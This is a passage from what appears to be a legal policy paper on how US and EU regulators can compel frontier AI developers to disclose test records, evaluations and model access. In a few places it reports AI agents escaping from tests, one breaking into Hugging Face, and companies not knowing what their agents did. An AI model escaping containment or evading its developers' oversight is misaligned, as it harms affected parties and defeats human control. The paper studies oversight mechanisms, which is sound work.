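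The government would also have to show that it needed to inspect without a warrant. A junkyard can move stolen parts overnight and a developer can delete logs, but a legal duty to preserve logs might prevent deletion with less intrusion, as the developer would surely argue. A drafter who wants standing access may do better to avoid this dispute by adopting the *Barlow's* model, in which the agency inspects on a neutral schedule and gets a warrant if the developer refuses. The agency would still not need to show suspicion, and the developer would get its hearing.

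### Subpoenas and investigative demands

Agencies more often obtain records through an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without first asking a judge. A civil investigative demand is similar but can also require written answers and testimony. Agencies have to show little to justify either one, because of a line of cases that began with a dispute over newspapers' payroll records.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a federal official subpoenaed two newspaper companies' records to find out whether they were breaking wage law. The companies argued that he first had to prove the law covered them. This was an early version of the circular demand, since the records would help show whether the law applied. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, ruling that it was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation and the documents were relevant to it.

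*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) went further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had obtained an order against price-fixing by salt producers and then demanded reports on their compliance. Justice Jackson wrote that the agency, like a grand jury, could investigate on suspicion of a violation or "even just because it wants assurance" that there is none. A court should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

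In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the tax authority wanted to re-examine a laundry company's old returns. The Supreme Court said the authority must show four things: the investigation has a legitimate purpose, the records may be relevant to that purpose, the authority does not already have them, and it has followed the required procedures. The Court rejected the company's argument that the authority needed probable cause to suspect fraud. Courts have since applied versions of this test to other agencies.

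*McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017) shows how little a judge then has to decide. A woman lost her warehouse job after failing a strength test three times on her return from maternity leave. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, asked her employer for the names and contact details of other workers who had taken the test. The trial judge thought the commission did not need them yet, and the appeals court reconsidered the question from scratch. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told the appeals court to defer to the trial judge unless he had abused his discretion. It also said the trial judge has the narrow task of checking that the complaint is valid and the material relevant, without predicting whether the complaint will succeed.

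An agency can issue a subpoena without probable cause, meaning good grounds to suspect a particular violation, because a subpoena intrudes less than a search. The company collects the documents itself, so no officer enters the building, and it can usually refuse and explain why to a judge before it faces any penalty. The agency also investigates before it accuses anyone, when it may not yet know whether there is a violation.

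The burden passes to the recipient at the enforcement hearing. A typical agency cannot punish a refusal itself, so it asks a court to order compliance. It files a sworn statement from an investigator, which can be short, covering the points in *Morton Salt* or *Powell*. The recipient must then show that the agency is acting for an improper purpose, such as harassment, or that the demand is unreasonable. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the appeals court would not narrow a relevant demand merely because it was expensive. The company had to show that compliance threatened to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations.

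A recipient who suspects bad faith also faces a circular problem, because the evidence needed to prove it is in the agency's files. Under *United States v. Clarke* (2014), a taxpayer may question the tax official about motives after pointing to specific facts that plausibly suggest an improper one. The taxpayer need not prove the motive first, but a bare accusation is not enough. This rule would also suit requests to developers.

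### The demands served on AI developers

Federal and state investigators have used these powers against frontier developers since September 2026. At the end of that month, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the subpoena, which also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI did not publicly contest it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company looked forward to providing information.

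On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it needs both kinds of material to compare what the companies told the public with what happened inside.

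Federal law requires an FTC demand to state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply to it. The FTC does not have to explain why it wants each document, so the demand is only partly a reasoned request. A company can petition the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission must go to court to enforce the demand.

Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the investigation also covers METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. If a developer shares its transcripts with an outside evaluator, an agency can therefore seek them from the evaluator as well.

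On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of November 4, it had announced no legal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC did not need proof of a violation to make the demands, so they are not evidence that either company committed one.

### Claims of retaliation

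The low showing required of an agency rests on the assumption that it is acting in good faith. Two recent disputes tested that assumption, because the recipients said the demands were punishment for speech.

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, reported that companies' advertisements appeared beside antisemitic posts on X. In May 2025, the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. The demand covered all of the group's studies of social-media advertising, the data and code needed to replicate them, and its budgets, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington.

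Media Matters sued without waiting for the FTC to seek enforcement. The trial court found that the group would probably prove retaliation and blocked the demand. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reported that the appeals court declined to suspend that ruling. Media Matters had unusually good evidence. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, numerous public statements by the agency's chairman and others showed that the investigation was partisan. The ACLU supported Media Matters in court, so its account is an ally's, but courts had also blocked investigations of the group by the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri as probable retaliation.

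The appeal did not quickly clarify the law, because the FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026, and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The agency told the court that a settlement with advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid an adverse decision. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the agency dropped similar demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two other groups that track misinformation, at about the same time.

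Two weeks later, the Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed records, including donor information, from a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres while investigating whether it had misled people. The state argued that the group had suffered no injury yet, because no court had ordered it to comply. All nine justices disagreed. They reasoned that the subpoena itself would deter donors from associating with the group, so it caused an injury as soon as the state issued it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026).

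The ruling lets the group sue in federal court but does not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for subpoena recipients, especially where a demand burdens speech or association. The ruling mainly affects timing, because a recipient with a plausible constitutional injury can go to court first. This may delay an investigation, but the recipient still has to prove its claim.

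A developer would struggle to apply this reasoning to a run log, because letting a regulator count test runs doesn't make anyone give up a political association. Infobae reports that Anthropic predicted, in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. But the company's prediction is much weaker evidence of officials' motives than the officials' own statements about them.

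The argument would be stronger if an agency asked for a developer's correspondence with journalists or the names of employees who had criticised the government. An evaluator such as METR might have a stronger argument still, because it depends on people being willing to talk to it. An agency that only wants test records can reduce the risk of a long preliminary dispute by not asking for this material.

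### Discovery in a lawsuit

A litigant starts in a weaker position than an agency because it may have to defeat a motion to dismiss before seeing any documents.

Once discovery opens in federal court, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies the tests of relevance and proportionality. The material must also be unprivileged, but it does not have to be admissible at trial. To judge proportionality, the court considers six factors:

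- how important the issues in the lawsuit are;
- how much money is at stake;
- each side's relative access to the relevant information;
- each side's resources;
- how important the material is for resolving the issues;
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

The rule divides the burden between the two sides. The committee that moved proportionality into this part of the rule in 2015 wrote that the change neither requires the requester to address every factor nor lets the other side refuse simply by asserting that a request is disproportionate. Each party should explain what it knows best. The requester explains how the records bear on the issues, and the party that objects to the cost has to supply the details, since it is often the only one that has them. This is close to the split burden that suits requests to developers.

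The parties' relative access to information became an explicit factor in 2015, and it helps a developer's opponents more than any other factor. The committee was thinking of lawsuits where one side, often an individual, has almost no information and the other has a great deal. It wrote that the side with more information often bears a heavier burden of responding to discovery requests, "and properly so".

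But relative access is one factor among six, with no fixed weight. A judge could accept that only the developer has a set of records and still refuse a request for them because they matter little to the claim. The factor also doesn't help a plaintiff whose case ends before discovery starts. A trial judge decides disputes over requests, and appeals courts seldom intervene before the case is over. Rule 26(b)(2)(B) separately covers data that is hard to retrieve, and Rule 26(c) covers protective orders.

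### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act give their enforcers

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act contains an express power to subpoena or inspect a developer's records. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports and reviews those about critical safety incidents, but the law gives it no right to see the files behind any report. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation by a large developer. A developer that redacts a published document must describe its reasons as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. The law does not say who may ask to see the full version.

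SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer in retaliation lawsuits, but it has no comparable rule for disputes over records. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a danger must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the report contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

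California's Attorney General can fill much of the gap with an older power. Section 11181 of the California Government Code lets the head of a state department who is conducting an investigation inspect records and subpoena anything "pertinent or material" to it. The Attorney General qualifies as head of the state's Department of Justice. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that a court can enforce such a subpoena even when no formal hearing is pending. A company that disobeys the court's order can be punished for contempt.

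SB 53 still matters to a subpoena because it imposes duties on developers, and the Attorney General can investigate breaches of them. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, which, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out, makes the commitments in those frameworks legally binding. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Because of that exception, what employees knew when the company published a claim is relevant, which helps justify a request for release memos as well as test results.

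DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says New York's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority under the RAISE Act. The rulemaking power is broad, but the enforcement power in the Senate's text is not. The department's new AI office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it. Larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, require a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Developers must name a contact person to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act sets no deadline for answering them and no penalty for a poor answer.

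The office could use its rulemaking power to reduce its need for inquiries. The Act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. A rule might require developers to report how many times they ran each dangerous-capability test. A rule creating a right to enter offices and search servers would be harder to defend, because the Act mentions reporting and publication but not inspection.

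New York's Attorney General, like California's, has an older subpoena power. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, so it might not reach a single omission from one report. Both states' AI laws could also face a federal challenge, as DWT warns developers. If a court struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the attorneys general would keep their general subpoena powers but would have to tie their requests to another law.

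### A request for the unreported runs

The developer in the earlier example published a 20% score on a biological-weapons test and withheld a 41% result from one of its nine runs. A requester that knows only the published score asks for a list of every run of the test on any version of the model, with dates, settings and scores.

| Route | What the requester must show | Developer's best objection | Likely result |
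|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access, if a legislature grants it | That the inspection follows the statute or, if it needs a warrant, a neutral schedule | The statute allows searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids | Access, if the statute is valid |
| California Attorney General's subpoena | That the runs are relevant to an investigation of compliance with SB 53 | The demand is too broad or has an improper purpose | Access |
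| Federal discovery by an investor | A claim that survives dismissal, and a relevant and proportional request | The investor has no facts showing that the report was misleading | No access if the court dismisses the claim; otherwise probably access |

The Attorney General has an easy case. The nine runs bear on whether the company followed its policy and whether its published score misled anyone. The Attorney General does not have to suspect that there was more than one run before asking for a list. The request is also definite, whereas the developer could object much more strongly to a demand for every document about the model's safety. To resist the request for a list, the developer would have to show improper motive or serious disruption, and exporting a run log would cause little disruption.

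An investor would need a different legal claim, since only the Attorney General can sue for these violations of SB 53. Suppose the developer has sold shares to the public and the investor alleges securities fraud. Federal law requires the complaint to identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. It also generally halts discovery while the court considers a motion to dismiss. The investor therefore has to explain what was wrong with the 20% claim before discovery can reveal the 41% result. Unless an employee or another investigation reveals the run first, the developer will probably win without producing any records.

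If the claim survives, the same investor has a strong case for requesting the list, because only the developer has it, producing it would cost little, and the runs are central to the dispute. A request for the checkpoint would be much harder to justify, because the investor could learn the score from the log.

Under the *Morton Salt* rule, an agency can even ask about models that nobody outside the company has heard of. A state attorney general who wants assurance that a developer is complying with SB 53 can ask it to list all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally, without pointing to a gap in any published report. The threshold showing is therefore seldom the main obstacle for an agency with subpoena power. But the agency still has to think of the question and ask it again whenever the company trains a new model, whereas a bank examiner returns every year without being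 prompted.

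## How much must be shown in EU law: the AI Act's requests and model evaluations

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, an express power to demand a frontier developer's records. California's and New York's AI laws give regulators no such express power. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the Act's enforcement in this area. The power covers developers of general-purpose AI models. The Act calls the most capable of these "models with systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties to test them and reduce the dangers. Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only approach developers informally. Since then it has been able to compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

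The Commission can ask for records without suspecting a violation, but it must state a purpose. It has to show more to get access to the model itself than to get documents. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on how much explanation is enough under the Act, so the best guide is their case law on similar requests in competition cases.

### What a request must state

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require developers to draw up, as well as any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. The Commission's *Article 91* page has the current text.

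The word "necessary" applies only to the additional information. A developer therefore has little basis for disputing a request for the required documentation, since Article 53 obliges the developer to write a description of the model's training, testing and evaluation results so that the AI Office can ask for it.

In the earlier example of the nine biological-weapons test runs, the developer's documentation should contain evaluation results, but it might include only the published score. A list of all nine runs would then count as additional information, and the Commission would have to explain why it needed the list. It could do so easily, because the developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate the model properly, and a single score does not show whether it did. The Commission would not need to know or even suspect that there were other runs.

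Every request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This barely makes it a reasoned request, since it must state a purpose but not reasons, whereas Article 92, on testing models, requires "purpose and reasons".

The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. The Commission can also make a request on behalf of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must then substantiate its need, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the panel's tasks.

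### Simple requests and binding decisions

In EU competition law, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a false or misleading answer. The company must comply with a formal decision, though it can challenge the decision in court.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Act keeps this distinction for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Article 91, which covers the underlying models, does not make the distinction. It does not mention a decision, and its list of what a request must contain closely resembles the list for a simple request in competition law. But it also says that the developer "shall supply the information requested".

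Before the AI Office sent its first requests for information, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that answering would become mandatory in August 2026, Agence Europe reported. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing to answer. The AI Office added to the confusion by titling its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A competition lawyer might conclude from that title that a reply was optional.

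If a reply is mandatory, a developer should be able to ask a court to review the request, since EU courts can generally review acts that bind a company. But if the request looks like an informal letter, the parties could dispute whether it is binding. The Commission could avoid this dispute by issuing a formal decision whenever it expects resistance. A developer would also do better to send any objections before the deadline than to rely on the word "simple" as a reason not to reply.

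### Necessity and reasons in competition law

Since at least 2024, lawyers have expected competition practice to shape the Commission's new powers. The law firm Orrick (2024), for example, drew lessons from that practice for AI developers. Two cases show what the courts require of the Commission and what they leave to the company.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P), the Commission suspected a cartel among cement producers. It inspected companies in 2008 and sent them several rounds of questions. In 2011 it ordered HeidelbergCement to answer a very long questionnaire about transactions in twelve countries over ten years. It explained that it was investigating restrictions on trade, market sharing, price coordination and related practices in cement and related products.

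The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the order in 2016 because this explanation was too vague. The Commission had to state clearly what it suspected, though it did not have to reveal its evidence or give a precise legal analysis. Under the court's reasoning, the two tests are linked because information can only be necessary for some purpose. If the purpose is vague, neither the company nor a judge can tell whether the requested information is necessary.

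The court also expected the Commission to be able to say more by 2011, because it had been investigating for more than two years and had already opened formal proceedings. This approach sensibly avoids the circular demand by letting a regulator that has seen nothing describe its concerns in general terms, while requiring it to be more specific as it learns more.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20), Meta challenged a 2020 Commission order to hand over every internal document that contained certain search terms, as part of an investigation into Facebook's use of data. Meta argued that the terms were so broad that they would bring in many irrelevant and private documents.

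The EU's General Court rejected Meta's challenge in 2023. It held that the Commission needed only reasonable grounds, when it made the request, to suppose that the documents would help it determine whether the suspected infringement had occurred. The request was still lawful even though some documents turned out to be useless. The court considered only the search terms Meta had specifically criticised, and refused to judge the terms as a whole. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, so it is worth checking the status of the appeal before relying on the judgment.

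Together, the cases divide the burden of justification much as US subpoena law does. The Commission must explain its purpose clearly enough that the request can be checked against it. The company must then identify which items go too far and explain why. A developer that objected only by calling a whole 50-question request excessive would probably lose, even if ten of the questions were excessive.

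The reasoning about competition requests may not fully apply to Article 91. The Commission uses competition requests to investigate suspected infringements, but it can use Article 91 to assess compliance without suspecting anyone. A court would probably let the Commission name a legal duty instead of a suspected infringement. "To assess compliance with the AI Act" might still be too vague, since the Act contains dozens of duties. A judge could compare a request for the nine runs with a more specific purpose, such as "to check whether the developer's evaluations before release met Article 55".

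### When the Commission may test the model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks across the EU from one of the most capable models, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

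The condition that earlier information was insufficient gives developers a reason to answer requests well. A developer that gives a thin reply about its nine test runs helps to show that the AI Office needs to run the test itself. The condition does not apply when the AI Office is investigating systemic risk, and the words "in particular" suggest that an alert from the panel is not required either. For models with systemic risk, the Commission could therefore go directly to an evaluation if it had good reasons.

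The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for access. It came into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation uses the term "decision" where Article 92 uses "request", which makes it much clearer that the demand for access is binding. The decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

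The access may include:

- use of the model through an API, the interface through which software sends it queries;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, meaning its learned parameters;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The list is not exhaustive. The only limits are that the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives and that the Commission can demand only the elements necessary to achieve them. The regulation does not require the Commission to try the API before asking for the weights. A developer that thought the API was enough would have to argue that the weights were unnecessary for that evaluation.

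The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the evaluators' queries would learn what they were looking for and could adjust the model or prepare a defence. But the logs also help a security team notice someone copying the weights. The regulation allows the order only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality, so a compromise may be possible, such as having an independent party keep the logs.

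These powers are of limited help with records. Evaluators with full access to a model can repeat a biological-weapons test, but they cannot learn from the model how often the developer ran the test or who saw the results. The Commission has to request that information under Article 91. It is also unclear whether access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" includes earlier checkpoints, since the developer could argue that the phrase means only the model it released.

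### The Commission's outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the Scientific Panel.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider earlier appointments by the Commission and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not say that such a contract disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would make qualified experts hard to find, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by testing them for developers.

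Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements, and the expert must promise to keep the developer's information confidential. A developer can object that an expert fails the Act's criteria, but the objection ends the appointment only if the developer proves it "manifestly and unequivocally". This is a much heavier burden than any the Commission must meet to begin the evaluation, and the developer may know little about the expert's finances. The Commission can also end an appointment on its own initiative if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect business secrets.

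### Source code as a last resort

The AI Act is stricter about source code when the requester is a national authority. These authorities supervise "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They have full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, where relevant and necessary to their tasks. But under Article 74(13), an authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted tests, audits and checks based on the developer's data and documentation, or those must have proved insufficient.

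This second condition, exhaustion, adds to the requester's burden. The authority has to explain what it would learn from the code, as it would under a necessity test alone, and also show that it could not have learned the same thing in a less intrusive way. It may need to carry out several other checks first and document why each one failed. The developer can keep offering further documents or demonstrations and argue that the authority has not yet exhausted the alternatives.

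The weight of the burden depends on the phrase "proved insufficient". If an authority has to try a check before calling it insufficient, the developer can delay access by months. The condition is much easier to meet if the authority can instead explain in advance why the check could never answer the question. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* reasoned in this second way about TrueAllele's source code.

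A simple calculation shows when an exhaustion condition is worth having. Let *L* be the expected harm from disclosing the code, *s* the chance that a less intrusive check answers the question, and *c* the cost of trying that check first, including any harm caused by the delay. Trying it first makes sense if

*s* × *L* > *c*.

If disclosure would cause an expected €1 million of harm (*L*) and another check has a 40% chance of success (*s*), it is worth spending up to €400,000 on that check first. For a log of test runs, *L* might be €10,000, and *s* would be close to zero because no outside test shows how often a developer ran its own tests. Requiring an authority to exhaust other checks before seeing the log would only cause delay.

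The AI Act seems to follow this logic in part, since it attaches the condition to source code but not to documents or data. It is less consistent across regulators, because the Commission can demand a frontier model's weights without first exhausting other options, even though leaked weights are far more dangerous than a recruitment tool's leaked code. One possible justification is that delaying an investigation also does more harm when it concerns a frontier model.

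| What the regulator wants | What it must show |
|---|---|
| Documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 | A legal basis and a purpose |
| Additional information from the developer | Also that the information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Access to a model to assess compliance | Purpose and reasons, and that the information it has is insufficient |
| Access to a model to investigate systemic risk | Purpose and reasons, and that the model is one with systemic risk |
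| A high-risk system's source code | Necessity, and that other checks are exhausted or insufficient |
| Urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market | A risk of serious damage, and an infringement at first sight |

The last row, which comes from the implementing regulation, is the only one where the Commission needs evidence that the developer has broken the law. At that stage, the Commission goes beyond asking for information and restricts the company's business.

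### Business secrets and the Commission's file

A developer cannot withhold a record from the European Commission by calling it a trade secret, though secrecy affects who else may see it. For documents obtained for formal proceedings, the Commission's implementing regulation puts the burden of justifying secrecy on whoever supplied them. The Commission can require that person to substantiate the claim for each document or part of a document, and to provide a redacted version with a short description of every redaction. If the person does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

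If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, or finds that an overriding interest favours disclosure, it must give the owner of the information a week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision to go ahead and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. A week gives a company little time to ask a court to intervene.

The developer has a right to see the Commission's evidence only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, so it cannot check the file to learn what prompted a request while deciding whether to answer it. A US taxpayer who points to specific facts suggesting bad faith can question the official who issued a summons. The regulation gives developers no similar right at this stage. They therefore rely heavily on the Commission's stated purpose, which is a good reason for courts to insist that it be clear.

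Once the developer receives the findings, it gets every document they mention, with secrets redacted. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, except for the internal documents of the Commission and bodies such as the Scientific Panel. These advisers cannot be employees of the developer or pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers if disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the defence.

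These rules also affect third parties. If an evaluator or a hacked company gives the Commission its own logs, the developer's outside advisers may eventually read them. The rules treat anyone who supplies documents voluntarily as having agreed to this. An evaluator that has promised its sources confidentiality should therefore consider whether to wait for a formal request.

### The first requests

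The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives this date. Mondaq's date of August 29 cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the requests had already gone out. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen. August 29 was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions that she posted about the matter that weekend.

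The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, but did not publish a list. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better.

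The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks. The Commission could point to a visible gap at those companies, but for the safety questions it relied mainly on the importance of the models.

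By early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests, including the one that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had sent it incident reports, but Virkkunen said it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

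Some press accounts date the questions about these incidents to October. Virkkunen's account is more specific, and the October reports may have conflated the August requests with what came later. Either way, the sequence follows the approach in *HeidelbergCement*. The Commission first asked many companies general questions, then asked two of them narrower ones once it had incidents to ask about.

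As of December 6, the Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The two companies may have a good argument that the incidents fall outside the Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought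 it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a reason to regulate such incidents, but it does not show that the Act covers them. The Act's exemption for testing depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, which normally means supplying it to customers, not on where the damage occurs.

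The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Including development would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the matter, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a developer can answer that the duty begins only when it markets the model, even though it then covers how the model was built, so a model that is never marketed would not trigger it.

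Both companies briefed the Commission on the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and Virkkunen said they had reported them as the Act requires. This gives the Commission some support, but it is weak evidence of what the law means, because a cautious company might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

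The dispute over whether the Act applies should matter less to a request for records than to a fine. Whether a model was already on the market, whether it shared components with a released product and whether European customers suffered harm are questions of fact, and the developer has most of the information needed to answer them. If the Commission had to prove that the Act applied before requesting records, it would need the records to prove that it could request them. The US Supreme Court rejected such a requirement in *Oklahoma Press*, and an EU court would have good reason to do the same. The court could still refuse a request if the Act would not apply on any version of the facts.

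The Commission can reduce the risk by connecting its questions to a released model. In the example, the 41% score came from a checkpoint that the developer tested before release, so the developer might claim the exemption. But the released model came from that checkpoint, and the Act requires documentation of its testing process. The Commission could say it was checking whether that documentation was complete.

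It would have a much harder time with a model that the developer uses only internally and never intends to release. California's Attorney General could ask about such a model more confidently, because SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risks from internal use.

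## Preserving, finding and naming the records

A regulator can't use its power to ask about an internal model unless it knows the model exists. The records must also still exist when the request arrives, and the request has to describe files the regulator has never seen.

### Knowing that a model exists

When a developer releases a model, customers, researchers and competitors soon find out what it can do, but they have no such access to a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain how this disrupts the usual sequence of enforcement. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the rules. For an internal model, whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how the company uses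 it. But until the regulator has shown that the law applies, it can't compel the company to disclose those facts.

Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But officials could send requests only to companies they knew the law covered, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years with a powerful internal system, and officials would probably find out only if a whistleblower told them or the company released the system.

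Under *Oklahoma Press*, a US agency with subpoena power can subpoena records to find out whether a law covers the recipient, so for such an agency the legal part of this problem is smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest. The practical part remains, because an agency can ask the few well-known developers to list their internal models but would hardly think to ask a trading firm that had quietly trained a large model for its own use.

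### How far reports, registers and insiders help

Regulators receive some information without having to request it, through periodic reports on internal use. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same risk summaries every three months as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), except that a developer covered by the New York act needs the state office's agreement to use a different schedule. Illinois will also require periodic summaries, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

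Neither California nor New York requires the summary to name a model, give the number of tests or include the results. A developer that assessed all its internal use in one document could comply without revealing how many models it had. Kwon and Casper also point out that neither law gives the regulator a way to verify a summary.

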